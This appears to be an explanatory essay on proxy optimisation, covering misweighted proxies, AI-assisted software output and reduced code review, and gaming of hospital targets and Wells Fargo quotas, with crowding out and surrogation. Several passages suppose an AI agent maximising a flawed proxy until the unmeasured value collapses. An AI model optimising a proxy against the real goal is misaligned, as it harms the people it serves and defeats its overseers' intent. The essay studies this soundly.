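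*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example in which the harm from optimising a proxy depends on how far the unmeasured good can fall. The world has an amount of happiness, x, and an amount of beauty, y. Its value is x + y, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. The proxy measures only happiness. If beauty cannot fall below zero, maximising the proxy produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, for a total value of about 4.25, when 6.6 was possible. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness reaches about 4.32 and total value drops to about −95.7. The system would destroy 100 units of beauty to gain 0.07 of happiness because the proxy does not count beauty.

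Neth finds the compactness condition too weak because it does not guarantee any harm when the floors are high. If the world starts with 2 of each, for a total of 4, pursuing only happiness raises the total to 4.25, a small improvement. Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly do damage in such a world.

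Neth instead proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today. By the first theorem, maximising the proxy must then leave things worse than at the start. The recommendation example just meets this condition, because the best possible total with well-being at zero is 17.3, slightly below the starting value. People can often judge whether the condition holds without measuring anything. A call-centre manager may have no measure of helpfulness and still be sure that no volume of calls would make up for a complete lack of it.

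All these results describe where optimisation ends, but not how quickly it gets there. A department that keeps its targets for a year and then reorganises may never get close to the outcome in the bottom row of the table.

### Proxies that include everything, but crudely

Neth also objects that many proxies don't leave anything out. A hospital might know that it cares about waiting times, survival and comfort, but not how much weight each deserves, and so add up a score for each. Such a proxy includes every attribute and gets only the trade-offs wrong, so the two theorems don't apply to it.

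*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this objection. It studies *tradeoff proxies*, which rise whenever any of the attributes people care about rises, but may trade one attribute for another at the wrong rate. Optimising such a proxy at least leads to a state where no attribute can rise without another falling, but many states fit this description and some may be terrible. The paper proves that, if the range of possible states is bounded, there is a tradeoff proxy whose optimisation drives value down to the level of the worst state that fits this description.

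For example, an AI agent that runs a restaurant might have accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction. A proxy can increase with both and still be highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and customer satisfaction is zero. In the recommendation example, the worst outcome such a proxy can produce puts everything into one attribute, for a total of 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes can therefore do worse than the one that omitted two, which ended at 14.1.

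But this result proves only that a bad tradeoff proxy exists. As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, it gives no reason to think that an ordinary, roughly sensible one will be bad. If the designers include all four attributes but give revenue and engagement double weight, optimisation ends at about 19.0, well above the start. With ten times the weight, it ends at about 15.5, below the start. In this example the final total is always 20 times the cosine of the angle between the proxy's weights and the true ones, which is distortion in the sense used for pay. The angle is 45 degrees when two attributes are left out, but only 18 degrees when two weights are doubled.

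Neth's objection therefore matters in practice, since a crude measure of everything that matters can easily work better than a precise measure of half of it. How often real proxies are badly misweighted is a separate question. For AI systems, Cross and colleagues say this depends on which proxies training tends to produce, which their model does not cover. In a different model, they show that a proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still be highest in a tiny region around the worst state, though they admit that their construction is not particularly natural. Because of such cases, they favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, over relying on training alone.

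### Evidence from software teams

Software companies are a good place to study these effects because their systems log nearly every step of the work. Developers submit changes to the code as *pull requests*, which colleagues normally review before someone merges them into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

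The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Part of this increase was a general upward trend. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and put the increase at about 1.46 times. Developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools, so even this estimate is uncertain.

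Developers probably did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output also rose when each developer adopted AI but barely changed at the announcement, when people responding only to the target should have reacted. The extra bug fixes are harder to interpret, because they may have repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

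The change showed up in code review, which the target left out. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Review catches defects and lets developers learn what their colleagues are building. Automated review may replace some of the defect-catching but probably little of the learning.

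The available measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become more lenient, and that neither figure measures outages or code that is hard to maintain. Such problems would take longer than ten months to appear.

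The pattern resembles the multitask model, with attention moving from an unmeasured task to a measured one, but the case is not a clean test. Reviewers facing three times as many pull requests would have run short of time even if nobody had set a target. The study also does not show that the change left the company worse off. The company got more and larger features but lost an unknown amount of human understanding of its own code.

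The choice of measure also changed how impressive the results looked. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. A company that measured progress by AI use would have reported great success, even though each pull request now cost more than ten times as much in AI fees.

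A broader study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between activity and results. It compared developers who used AI tools with developers who did not, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. The study did not examine targets, and the gap may just mean that testing, coordination and deciding what to build take as long as before. But a manager who rewarded coding activity could pay for nearly three times as much of it and get only 30 per cent more releases.

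### Weaker rewards, judgement and revised measures

The first remedy in the multitask model is to weaken the bonus on a measured task wherever that task takes time from valuable unmeasured work. The employer loses some measured output, but can avoid part of this loss by redesigning jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports grouping the most easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. A call centre could pay one team for each change of address it processes and give the team that handles disputed bills a flat salary. This works only if the tasks are separable, and would fail if callers tended to mention a disputed bill while changing their address.

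Another remedy is to add human judgement to the numbers. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that factories paying by the piece often monitor quality carefully as well. The software company could have senior engineers read a random sample of merged changes each month and rate how well the team understands them. The ratings would be rough and would differ between raters, which adds risk in Baker's sense. But they would cover understanding, which the count omits entirely, and giving a missing attribute a small weight can remove much of the distortion.

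Organisations can also revise the proxy as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value gained from devoting a little more of the limited resources to it. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity because they are so low. The designers' proxy was therefore good at first, but it became harmful because they kept it after revenue and engagement had caught up with the other two attributes.

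In the most effective version of this remedy, the designers repeatedly pick the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, optimise the balance between them, and hold the others constant. In the example, they would first trade well-being against revenue until both are about 5.2, which raises the total from 17.4 to 19.5. They would then trade diversity against engagement until both are about 4.7, which raises the total to 19.98, nearly the highest possible. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, this process always converges on the best state.

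Neth replies that anyone able to do this hardly needs a proxy. The designers would have to measure well-being to balance it against revenue, and they left it out because they couldn't measure it. Neth thinks it more plausible, especially in public policy, to optimise the best available proxy, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether overall value is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to judge, because the harm may appear late or have other causes. If the software company has a bad run of outages in 2027, its managers will have to work out whether the cause was reduced code review or the new product they launched that spring.

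## How people raise the number without serving the goal

The builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example neglected the details, but he did finish on time. People can also improve a figure without doing the measured work any better. For example, a call-centre agent can add a finished call to her total in seconds by hanging up on a difficult caller. This is gaming, and it works because her manager doesn't know how the call ended.

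### Four techniques and what the manager can't see

The mildest technique is doing just enough to meet a threshold. A hospital that treats most emergency patients in two hours can let them wait nearly four without hurting its score on a four-hour target. The manager sees how many patients were treated within four hours, but not how much sooner the hospital could have treated them. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a version from Soviet industry, where planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. A wise factory director would beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25, to avoid a harder target the next year.

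Choosing easy cases is a little worse. Surgeons can improve their death rates by turning away the sickest patients, who may have the most to gain from an operation. Deaths are rare in heart surgery and similar fields. If a surgeon performs 100 operations a year and normally loses two patients, one more death raises the rate by half. Managers know less than surgeons about how ill each patient was, and may never hear of those turned away. Bevan and Hood call the evidence that surgeons avoid the sickest patients anecdotal. They also report strong allegations that some ambulance services moved depots from the countryside into towns, where crews can more easily reach patients within the eight-minute target.

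A third technique is to redefine what counts. English hospitals had to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours of deciding to admit them, and inspectors found that staff had wheeled trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds. Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, that many doctors had stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead. Officials measured the wait only from the time of booking, so they missed the mornings patients had spent trying to get an appointment.

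False reporting is the most dishonest technique, and it is easiest when the people being judged keep the only record. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that nine hospital trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following incorrect procedures had made some of the changes, but others looked deliberate. At five of the nine trusts, the adjustments came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

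The more dishonest techniques do not always do more harm. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. This required no false records, but 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. In the terms of the multitask model, the hospital shifted effort from unmeasured work to measured work.

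### Why competition can weed out honest people

Some people refuse to game a measure, but competition may still favour those who game it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) starts from the fact that any competition must rank its competitors on a single scale, which is bound to be a proxy. Because the competitors' careers depend on the scale, it becomes a target even if nobody intended that.

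Competition can spread bad practices even when nobody tries to game the measure. Braganza cites a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which careless laboratories publish more, so their members get more of the jobs and train more of the next generation. Careless methods take over, even though no scientist in the model changes methods in response to incentives.

The same could happen to call-centre contractors. Suppose 10 per cent of a client's calls go to contractors that cut callers short and the rest go to careful ones. At each renewal the client shifts work towards the contractors with the lowest cost per call, which raises the ratio of hurried to careful calls by half. After six renewals the hurried contractors handle about 56 per cent of the calls. None of the contractors has changed its behaviour, so surveys of their managers' honesty would have shown no change.

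An earlier paper, Braganza (2019), *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulates this process with competitors who also have a conscience. In each round they choose how much effort to put in. Those who do badly on the proxy risk elimination, and slightly altered copies of the winners replace those eliminated. As in Baker's work on pay, an angle describes how far the proxy points away from the goal. In this model the angle can exceed 90 degrees, in which case practices aimed entirely at the proxy harm the goal.

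In the 2019 paper's simulations, corruption settles at a level that depends on the angle and on how much people want to do their jobs well. The paper does not predict total corruption, despite the word "inevitable" in its title. The 2022 paper also finds that wanting to do the job well can limit the pressure to serve only the proxy, though competition may still leave people unable to pursue a goal they all share, which Braganza calls *lock-in*.

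These simulations assume that some practices raise the proxy at the goal's expense, and that the winners' practices spread. The first assumption is rarely in doubt. Whether the second holds depends on the field. A town won't usually close its only emergency department because of a bad score, but the department's managers can lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood suggest that honest managers who stay may start gaming once they see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

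### England's four-hour target

From 2001 the British government published a star rating for each hospital trust in England, based on about 50 targets. A trust runs one or more hospitals, and managers whose trusts did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. One target was that emergency patients should go home or move to a ward within four hours of arriving. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in April to June 2004, although more people were using emergency departments. The National Audit Office also found evidence that patients were more satisfied.

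Bevan and Hood used inspections, audits, research and surveys of doctors to examine how much of this improvement was real. Some hospitals had brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials were measuring their performance. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours of entering the building, which may have delayed the ambulances in reaching other emergencies. In the studies they cite, which cover several health targets, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations appeared to be gaming. But nobody had audited the figures systematically, and Bevan and Hood concluded that they could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

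In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) checked data from all 155 English hospital trusts for gaming and for effort diverted from unmeasured work. They found that waiting times fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of any of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) examines how the deadline affected patients. The data, described in the economists' 2018 working paper, cover 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the government required hospitals to meet the deadline for 95 per cent of patients. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed that target in any week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average fee for treating a patient.

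The target applied to every public hospital in England, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began, so Gruber and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare against. Instead they used the distribution of waiting times, which spikes sharply just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to waits under three hours and over six hours and 40 minutes, where they assumed the target made no difference, and extended it across the gap to estimate what the waits would have been without the target. In the published version, the target shortened the stay of the patients it affected by 21 minutes.

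Estimating the effect on deaths was harder because the deadline moves some patients from after the four-hour mark to before it, which changes the mix on each side even if nobody's treatment changes. Gruber and colleagues estimated what the death rate before the mark would have been if only the mix had changed, and attributed the remaining difference to the target. This assumes that doctors did not choose healthier patients to hurry through. As a check, they repeated the calculation for characteristics the target could not alter, such as age, and found no effect. Differences in illness that the records missed could still bias the result.

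The target reduced deaths within 30 days by an estimated 14 per cent among the patients it affected. In the working paper, the reduction falls to 3 per cent after a year. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to the wards. The extra patients received hardly any treatment, which suggests that hospitals admitted them mainly to meet the target. Government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5 per cent.

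The extra admissions might themselves have saved lives, so Gruber and colleagues compared the target's effects by how severely ill patients were and by how crowded the wards were. The effect on waits varied with severity but little with crowding, while the effect on admissions varied with crowding but little with severity. The reduction in deaths varied with severity and not with crowding, which points to shorter waits as the cause. This evidence is not conclusive, because severely ill patients differ from others in more than their waits.

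The three studies reach different verdicts partly because they address different questions. Bevan and Hood asked whether the reported figures could be trusted. A few well-documented cases are enough to raise doubts, but they can't show how common gaming was. Kelman and Friedman looked across all the trusts, an approach that might miss tricks used by only a minority or only in the last few minutes before the deadline. Gruber and colleagues had data on the length of each patient's stay from a later period, when fines were heavy, and found both a distortion and a benefit.

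Admitting a patient just to stop the clock is gaming, but hospitals seem to have responded to the pressure mostly by treating people sooner, which also served the goal. The estimate describes what would happen if the deadline were removed but hospitals kept the staff and computer systems they had acquired because of it, so it doesn't measure the target's full effect since it began, good or bad.

### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

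The American bank Wells Fargo wanted each household to hold eight of its products, under the slogan "Eight is great". A customer who chooses to buy a second or third product probably trusts the bank, so the number of products per household was a reasonable proxy for good relationships. The bank then turned this number into sales quotas for branch staff, whose pay and jobs depended on meeting them.

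In September 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that Wells Fargo employees might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards without customers' permission. The bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to two federal regulators and the Los Angeles authorities. A 2017 review of a longer period raised the possible number of unauthorised accounts to 3.5 million. Analysts inferred these totals from patterns in the bank's records, so some of the accounts may have been genuine. In 2020 the bank paid another $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

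Senior managers at Wells Fargo blamed dishonest individuals for improper sales, and the bank dismissed about 5,300 people over five years. In an April 2017 report, its independent directors instead blamed a distorted sales culture and performance management system, combined with aggressive pressure from managers. Leaders of the branch business had approved sales plans they expected only about half the regions to meet. Complaints about sales practices and the resulting departures rose until late 2013, then fell as the bank eased its goals. This timing supports the directors' explanation, because lower goals would not explain the fall if individual dishonesty were the cause.

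### How to detect gaming

Results that bunch just inside a threshold are often the first sign that people are gaming a target. Beyond the most common ambulance response time, the number of arrivals should fall with each extra minute, with some random variation. Bevan and Hood report that records at some English ambulance services instead showed a spike at the eight-minute target and very few arrivals just after it. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their times to under eight minutes.

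A spike can help an investigator decide where to look, but it doesn't establish what happened. An ambulance crew can hardly arrange to arrive seconds before the eight-minute mark repeatedly, so a sharp spike there suggests false records. But a doctor can choose to finish with a patient after three hours and 55 minutes, so the times behind the spike in emergency departments could be accurate.

Gruber and colleagues give two reasons to think the recorded waiting times were mostly genuine. In 2011–12, 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, though a few more false entries would have spared them fines and criticism. This shows only that hospitals could not or would not falsify without limit. The second reason is more convincing, because admissions, costs and deaths also changed abruptly at the four-hour mark, and changing the time on a form would not explain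 that.

Investigators can also compare the reported figure with one from a source that has no stake in it. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey said that they had. Faulty memories could explain part of this gap. If one patient in ten misremembered whether they had left within four hours, a true figure of 96 per cent would appear as about 87 per cent in the survey. About one in five would have to be wrong to explain the whole gap.

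Checking individual records gives clearer evidence. In 2002 the Audit Commission, then the auditor of local health spending, made spot checks at 41 trusts. It found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Treating every error as gaming would have meant accusing many people who were only careless.

### What limits gaming, and how people get round it

Random audits make false reporting risky even if they check few records. Suppose a hospital falsifies 60 of its 1,000 waiting times and an auditor picks 50 at random to compare with independent evidence. The sample has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record. But the audit won't catch a hospital that keeps patients outside in an ambulance, because the times it records are all correct. Bevan and Hood therefore also recommend unannounced visits, partly because staff often tip off inspectors.

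Auditors can fail too if they want the same number to rise. In Soviet industry, according to Bevan and Hood, the officials who supervised factories cared about the same success indicators as the factory directors, and they ignored gaming or even encouraged it. Goodhart had the same worry about governments that set targets. Audits can also fail when they are announced in advance, because a hospital then has time to bring in extra staff.

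People find it harder to aim at a number when the measure is undisclosed. Drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on, or what speed triggers them. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, points out that secrecy works only if people understand the goal, as students do when they know the subject of an exam but not the questions. Measures also tend not to stay secret, because people work out from the rewards what is being measured. Managers who know the measure may leak it, especially if their own bonuses depend on the results. Manheim suggests using a secret measure once and then replacing it, as examiners do with exam questions.

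Choosing the measures, or their weights, after the work is finished makes gaming harder still. But it lets whoever chooses them favour friends, and people may reasonably resent rules they could not have known. Picking the weights at random by a method announced beforehand removes the favouritism, though staff may still think it unfair if a colleague who did similar work gets a bigger bonus.

Paired measures are chosen so that the easiest way of gaming one makes the other worse. A call centre could pair the number of calls with the share of callers who ring back within a week. An agent who hangs up on people would then do well on the first and badly on the second. Manheim warns that more measures help little if people can cheat on all of them in the same way. Testing pupils in extra subjects, for example, won't stop them from cheating in exams.

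Wells Fargo partly checked its count of new accounts with a second measure, by giving employees credit for some accounts only once there was money in them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, some employees got round this by moving money from a customer's real account into an unauthorised one for long enough to earn the credit. Someone with no sales quota could have caught them by phoning a random sample of customers.

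## How targets, pay and monitoring change the people measured

A call-centre agent who hangs up on a difficult caller to raise her call count is gaming the target, and she knows she hasn't helped him. Targets can also change how much people want to help, or what they think helping means, and an employer could suffer this damage even after stopping all the gaming.

Suppose the experienced agents in a call centre help new colleagues with complicated bills without being asked. If the manager starts paying them 20p each time, they may start to see it as a badly paid chore. This is an example of *crowding out*, in which payment, fines or control weaken a person's own motives. If she orders them to spend at least ten minutes a day helping and tracks their screens to check, they may take offence and do exactly ten minutes. If she puts a running count of finished calls on the wall, they may start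 to believe that finishing calls is the job and that new colleagues are a distraction. A bigger payment might make up for the lost goodwill, but it would do little about the offence and could strengthen the belief that only paid work counts.

### Fines at Israeli day-care centres

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, which closed at four in the afternoon. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the child. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) first recorded late pick-ups for four weeks. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for coming more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

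| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups roughly doubled, from about 5 to 11 per cent of the total, and stayed high after the fine ended, though most parents still came on time. The fine was small, but late parents were paying at least the going rate for childcare, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came after half past four. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

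"A Fine Is a Price" offers two explanations, only one of which involves crowding out. In that one, parents may at first have seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they should not abuse. The fine turned the favour into a service with a price, and parents bought as much of it as they liked. After the fine ended, they still treated the waiting as a service, now with a price of zero.

Under the other explanation, parents' motives need not have changed. The contract did not mention late pick-ups, so parents who were often late might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine led parents to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they did not forget this when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini say their data cannot rule out either explanation.

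They find some support for the first explanation in another of their experiments, in which people received a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who were also promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered no extra money, and those promised 1 or 3 shekels did best. This experiment had no penalty, so learning that a penalty was mild cannot explain the result.

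The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the day-care data. Econlib quotes his complaint that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to speak to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) reported repeating the experiment at ten centres over 18 weeks, and this time the managers agreed that Rubinstein could phone them. Lateness again rose where there was a fine, and rose further once the fine ended.

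The second study also followed individual families, and those who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. This fits the information explanation slightly better than the idea that the fine weakened families' scruples, because the punctual families presumably had stronger scruples to lose. But the families who were often late may just have had more use for the extra time.

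In *Is a fine still a price*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) used online surveys to test whether fines weaken social motives. They described a day-care centre to respondents, introduced one of two fines or an appeal to social norms, and asked how they would behave. A second survey did the same for reporting income to the tax authorities. In both, fines reduced the bad behaviour, which returned to its old level when the fines ended. The surveys produced very little evidence that fines weakened social motives, although respondents reacted to the social appeals.

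The two original researchers replicated the day-care result once, in a short note, but a survey by other researchers did not. The survey is a weak test, as Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge, because its respondents were answering questions on a screen, not keeping a real teacher waiting. It may mostly show that people expect fines to work. A repeat at real day-care centres by an independent team would be stronger evidence than either. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that a small fine can backfire, but not that fines usually do.

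### Payment and interest in the work

Psychologists usually study crowding out by giving people an interesting puzzle, paying some of them to work on it, and then leaving everyone alone to see who carries on. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments on rewards. People who had expected money or a prize were less likely to continue afterwards. Unexpected rewards made no difference, and praise made people more likely to continue. A rival group led by Judy Cameron argued that only a few kinds of reward did harm, and found that rewards could increase interest in dull tasks.

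These experiments mostly measure what people do after the rewards stop, but employers usually intend to keep paying. A 2014 meta-analysis by Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues, which is closer to the employer's situation, found that people interested in their work performed better whether or not they also had incentives. Interest was the better predictor of quality, and incentives were the better predictor of quantity. A call centre that pays by the call can therefore expect more calls, but it would be unwise to rely on the payment to make those calls good.

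Recent evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) describes an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults. One in seven were willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but declined it when asked to consider a payment. The mention of money also made participants 9 percentage points less likely to think the vaccine was safe, perhaps because they wondered why anyone would need to pay them.

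That experiment recorded what people said they would do. In a Swedish trial in 2021, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered people about $24 to get vaccinated and used official records to see who did. The offer raised the vaccination rate by about 4 percentage points. The two results are compatible, because a payment can put off some hesitant people while persuading a larger number of others.

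*Do private incentives crowd out public good donations* (Lancker, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) separates crowding out from the ordinary effect of being paid. The researchers gave real money to 2,058 people in rural Senegal, who decided in two games how much of it to donate to a public cause. In one game, donors received a private benefit that depended on how much they gave, up to a threshold. Giving more than the threshold earned nothing extra in either game, so people who already gave more had no financial reason to give less when paid. Yet people who gave more than the threshold in the unpaid game gave 13 per cent less, on average, in the paid one.

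Some of this drop could be chance. People who are unusually generous in one game will tend to be less so in another, just as the top scorers on a test tend to do worse on a second one. But that would happen whichever game came first, and Lancker and colleagues found a strong drop only when the unpaid game came first. People may also have taken the threshold as a hint about how much to give, and the order of the games does less to rule this out. Those who played the paid game first already knew the threshold when they played the unpaid one, so a hint would have affected their donations in both games.

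Lancker and colleagues review earlier field experiments. Some found crowding out, in which payment weakened people's motives, several found mixed or no effects, and one found that payment strengthened people's motives. People can take a payment as a sign that society values what they do, which may make them keener to do it.

### Why control can reduce effort

Checking on staff may make the lazy work more but the willing work less. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) studied this with a two-player laboratory game. One player, the agent, starts with 120 points and decides how many to give to the other, the principal, who receives two points for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal can set a minimum or leave the choice open.

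Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. With a minimum of 5 points, the average gift was about 12, compared with 25 when the principal left the choice open. With a minimum of 20, the average was about 25, compared with 27 without one, because the selfish agents now had to give enough to make up for what the others held back. A low minimum therefore left the principal worse off than a high one or none. When Kosfeld and Falk asked the agents who reacted badly how they felt about the minimum, most said they took it as a sign of distrust.

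Some other laboratories have found a smaller effect. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) report that the share of people who dislike control differs between studies in different countries, and that the lost motivation outweighs the benefits of control in some studies but not in others. They suspect that a country's institutions affect how its people react, but say that systematic evidence is missing. The game also lasts only minutes, and a player who resents the principal has no job to lose.

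Researchers have studied electronic monitoring, such as software that counts keystrokes, records calls or tracks drivers' locations, in both workplaces and laboratories. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples from studies published between 1986 and 2022. They expected monitoring to improve performance, as an earlier meta-analysis had found, but the correlation was practically zero (−0.01). Monitored staff were slightly less satisfied (−0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11). They were also a little more likely to break rules or waste time (0.09), which monitoring is often meant to prevent.

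These effects are small. If a firm monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 per cent of the monitored half had more stress than the firm's median employee, compared with 46 per cent of the others. But the average may understate the effect at work, because it includes laboratory studies, which found no link with stress. In one of them, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, a task that would stress few people. The field studies found a correlation of 0.16.

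How managers use the data also seems to matter. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave staff feedback on their performance, and roughly zero when it did not. The correlation between monitoring and satisfaction was −0.25 when staff had performance targets and −0.08 when they did not, but both estimates are imprecise, so the true difference could be small.

Most of the field studies compared monitored and unmonitored staff without randomly assigning who was monitored. Managers may choose to monitor departments where people already waste time, so the misbehaviour may cause the monitoring. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and today's software records far more. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) reached similar conclusions from 94 samples with 23,461 people.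 It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but it did find more stress, whatever form the monitoring took. The two analyses draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent analyses would be.

Monitoring can help in some workplaces even if its average effect is zero. Siegel and colleagues mention a study in which airline captains saved fuel, especially when their airline gave them a specific limit to meet. The airline wanted lower fuel consumption and could measure it directly. A firm with a security problem may also have good reasons to monitor its staff, but there is little evidence that monitoring increases output.

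### When people mistake the measure for the goal

A manager whose job is to improve customer satisfaction may come to think that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Accounting researchers call this *surrogation*. She sincerely believes that whatever raises the score must be good for customers, so she is unlikely to notice when the score and their satisfaction diverge. An auditor looking for dishonesty would find none, because she isn't gaming the score.

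*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on surrogation, the tendency to act as though a measure were the aim it represents. Participants made decisions as managers of a firm, and the researchers varied whether the firm paid them on one measure of a strategic aim or on several. Those paid on one measure were the most likely to surrogate. Paying them on several reduced the tendency, perhaps because it was then harder to mistake any single number for the whole strategy.

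People who only wanted the money would also have pursued the measure, so Choi and colleagues needed to test whether managers were mistaking the measure for the goal. They found that managers still favoured the measure without the incentive, and even when favouring it cost them money. Their explanation is that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A manager trying to judge whether a decision will make customers happier may instead judge whether it will raise the score, which is easier.

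Managers can make this mistake without being paid for the number. In later experiments by Paul Black and colleagues, managers surrogated on a measure because the firm reported it to them, even though they knew it affected their pay no more than the other measures did. This supports Ridgway's 1956 suspicion that staff read any measure as a definition of what is important.

Jeremiah Bentley found that paying people on a measure can lead them to distort their decisions to suit it, which in turn leads them to believe that the measure does more for the goal than they had thought. This may be because the belief makes their conduct easier to justify. Both effects were weaker when people could explain their decisions in writing. A call centre could apply this by asking team leaders to add a paragraph to each month's figures on what they did and why.

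Some executives encourage surrogation on purpose. Jeff Reinking and colleagues studied 27 managers and found that senior ones designed their dashboards so that the people below them would pursue the numbers as if they were the strategy. The operational managers thought this improved results, at least when the dashboard was good. Their opinion isn't independent evidence that it did, but the practice makes some sense, because a call-centre agent with a caller on the line can't stop to consider the company's strategy. The danger is greater when the people who choose the numbers also start to treat them as the strategy. On one reading of the Wells Fargo scandal, this happened with the bank's count of products per household.

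The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a similar change in people's own values, which he calls *value capture*. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts using that version to decide what to do instead. For example, a woman buys a fitness tracker because she wants to be healthier, and a year later she cares about her daily step count. She walks in circles round the kitchen at 11 p.m. to reach 10,000 steps, although sleep would do more for her health.

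Surrogation is a mistake about whether a measure matches a goal, and better information could correct it. In value capture the goal itself changes, so the woman may no longer mind when someone tells her that sleep would be healthier. Nguyen's main objection is that she has let others work out what matters to her. A company or institution designed the number to suit many people, so it can't reflect her bad knee or her enjoyment of swimming.

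A simple number can also do people good. Plenty of people who buy a step counter walk more and feel better, and some would never have started without a clear target. Nguyen does not object to simple goals as such, and admires games for letting players pursue one for an evening and then drop it. A number that your pay or your place at university depends on is much harder to drop. Nguyen explains how value capture could do harm but doesn't measure how often it happens, and an outsider would struggle to tell a captured value from one that somebody has reconsidered and changed.

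### Piece rates at Safelite

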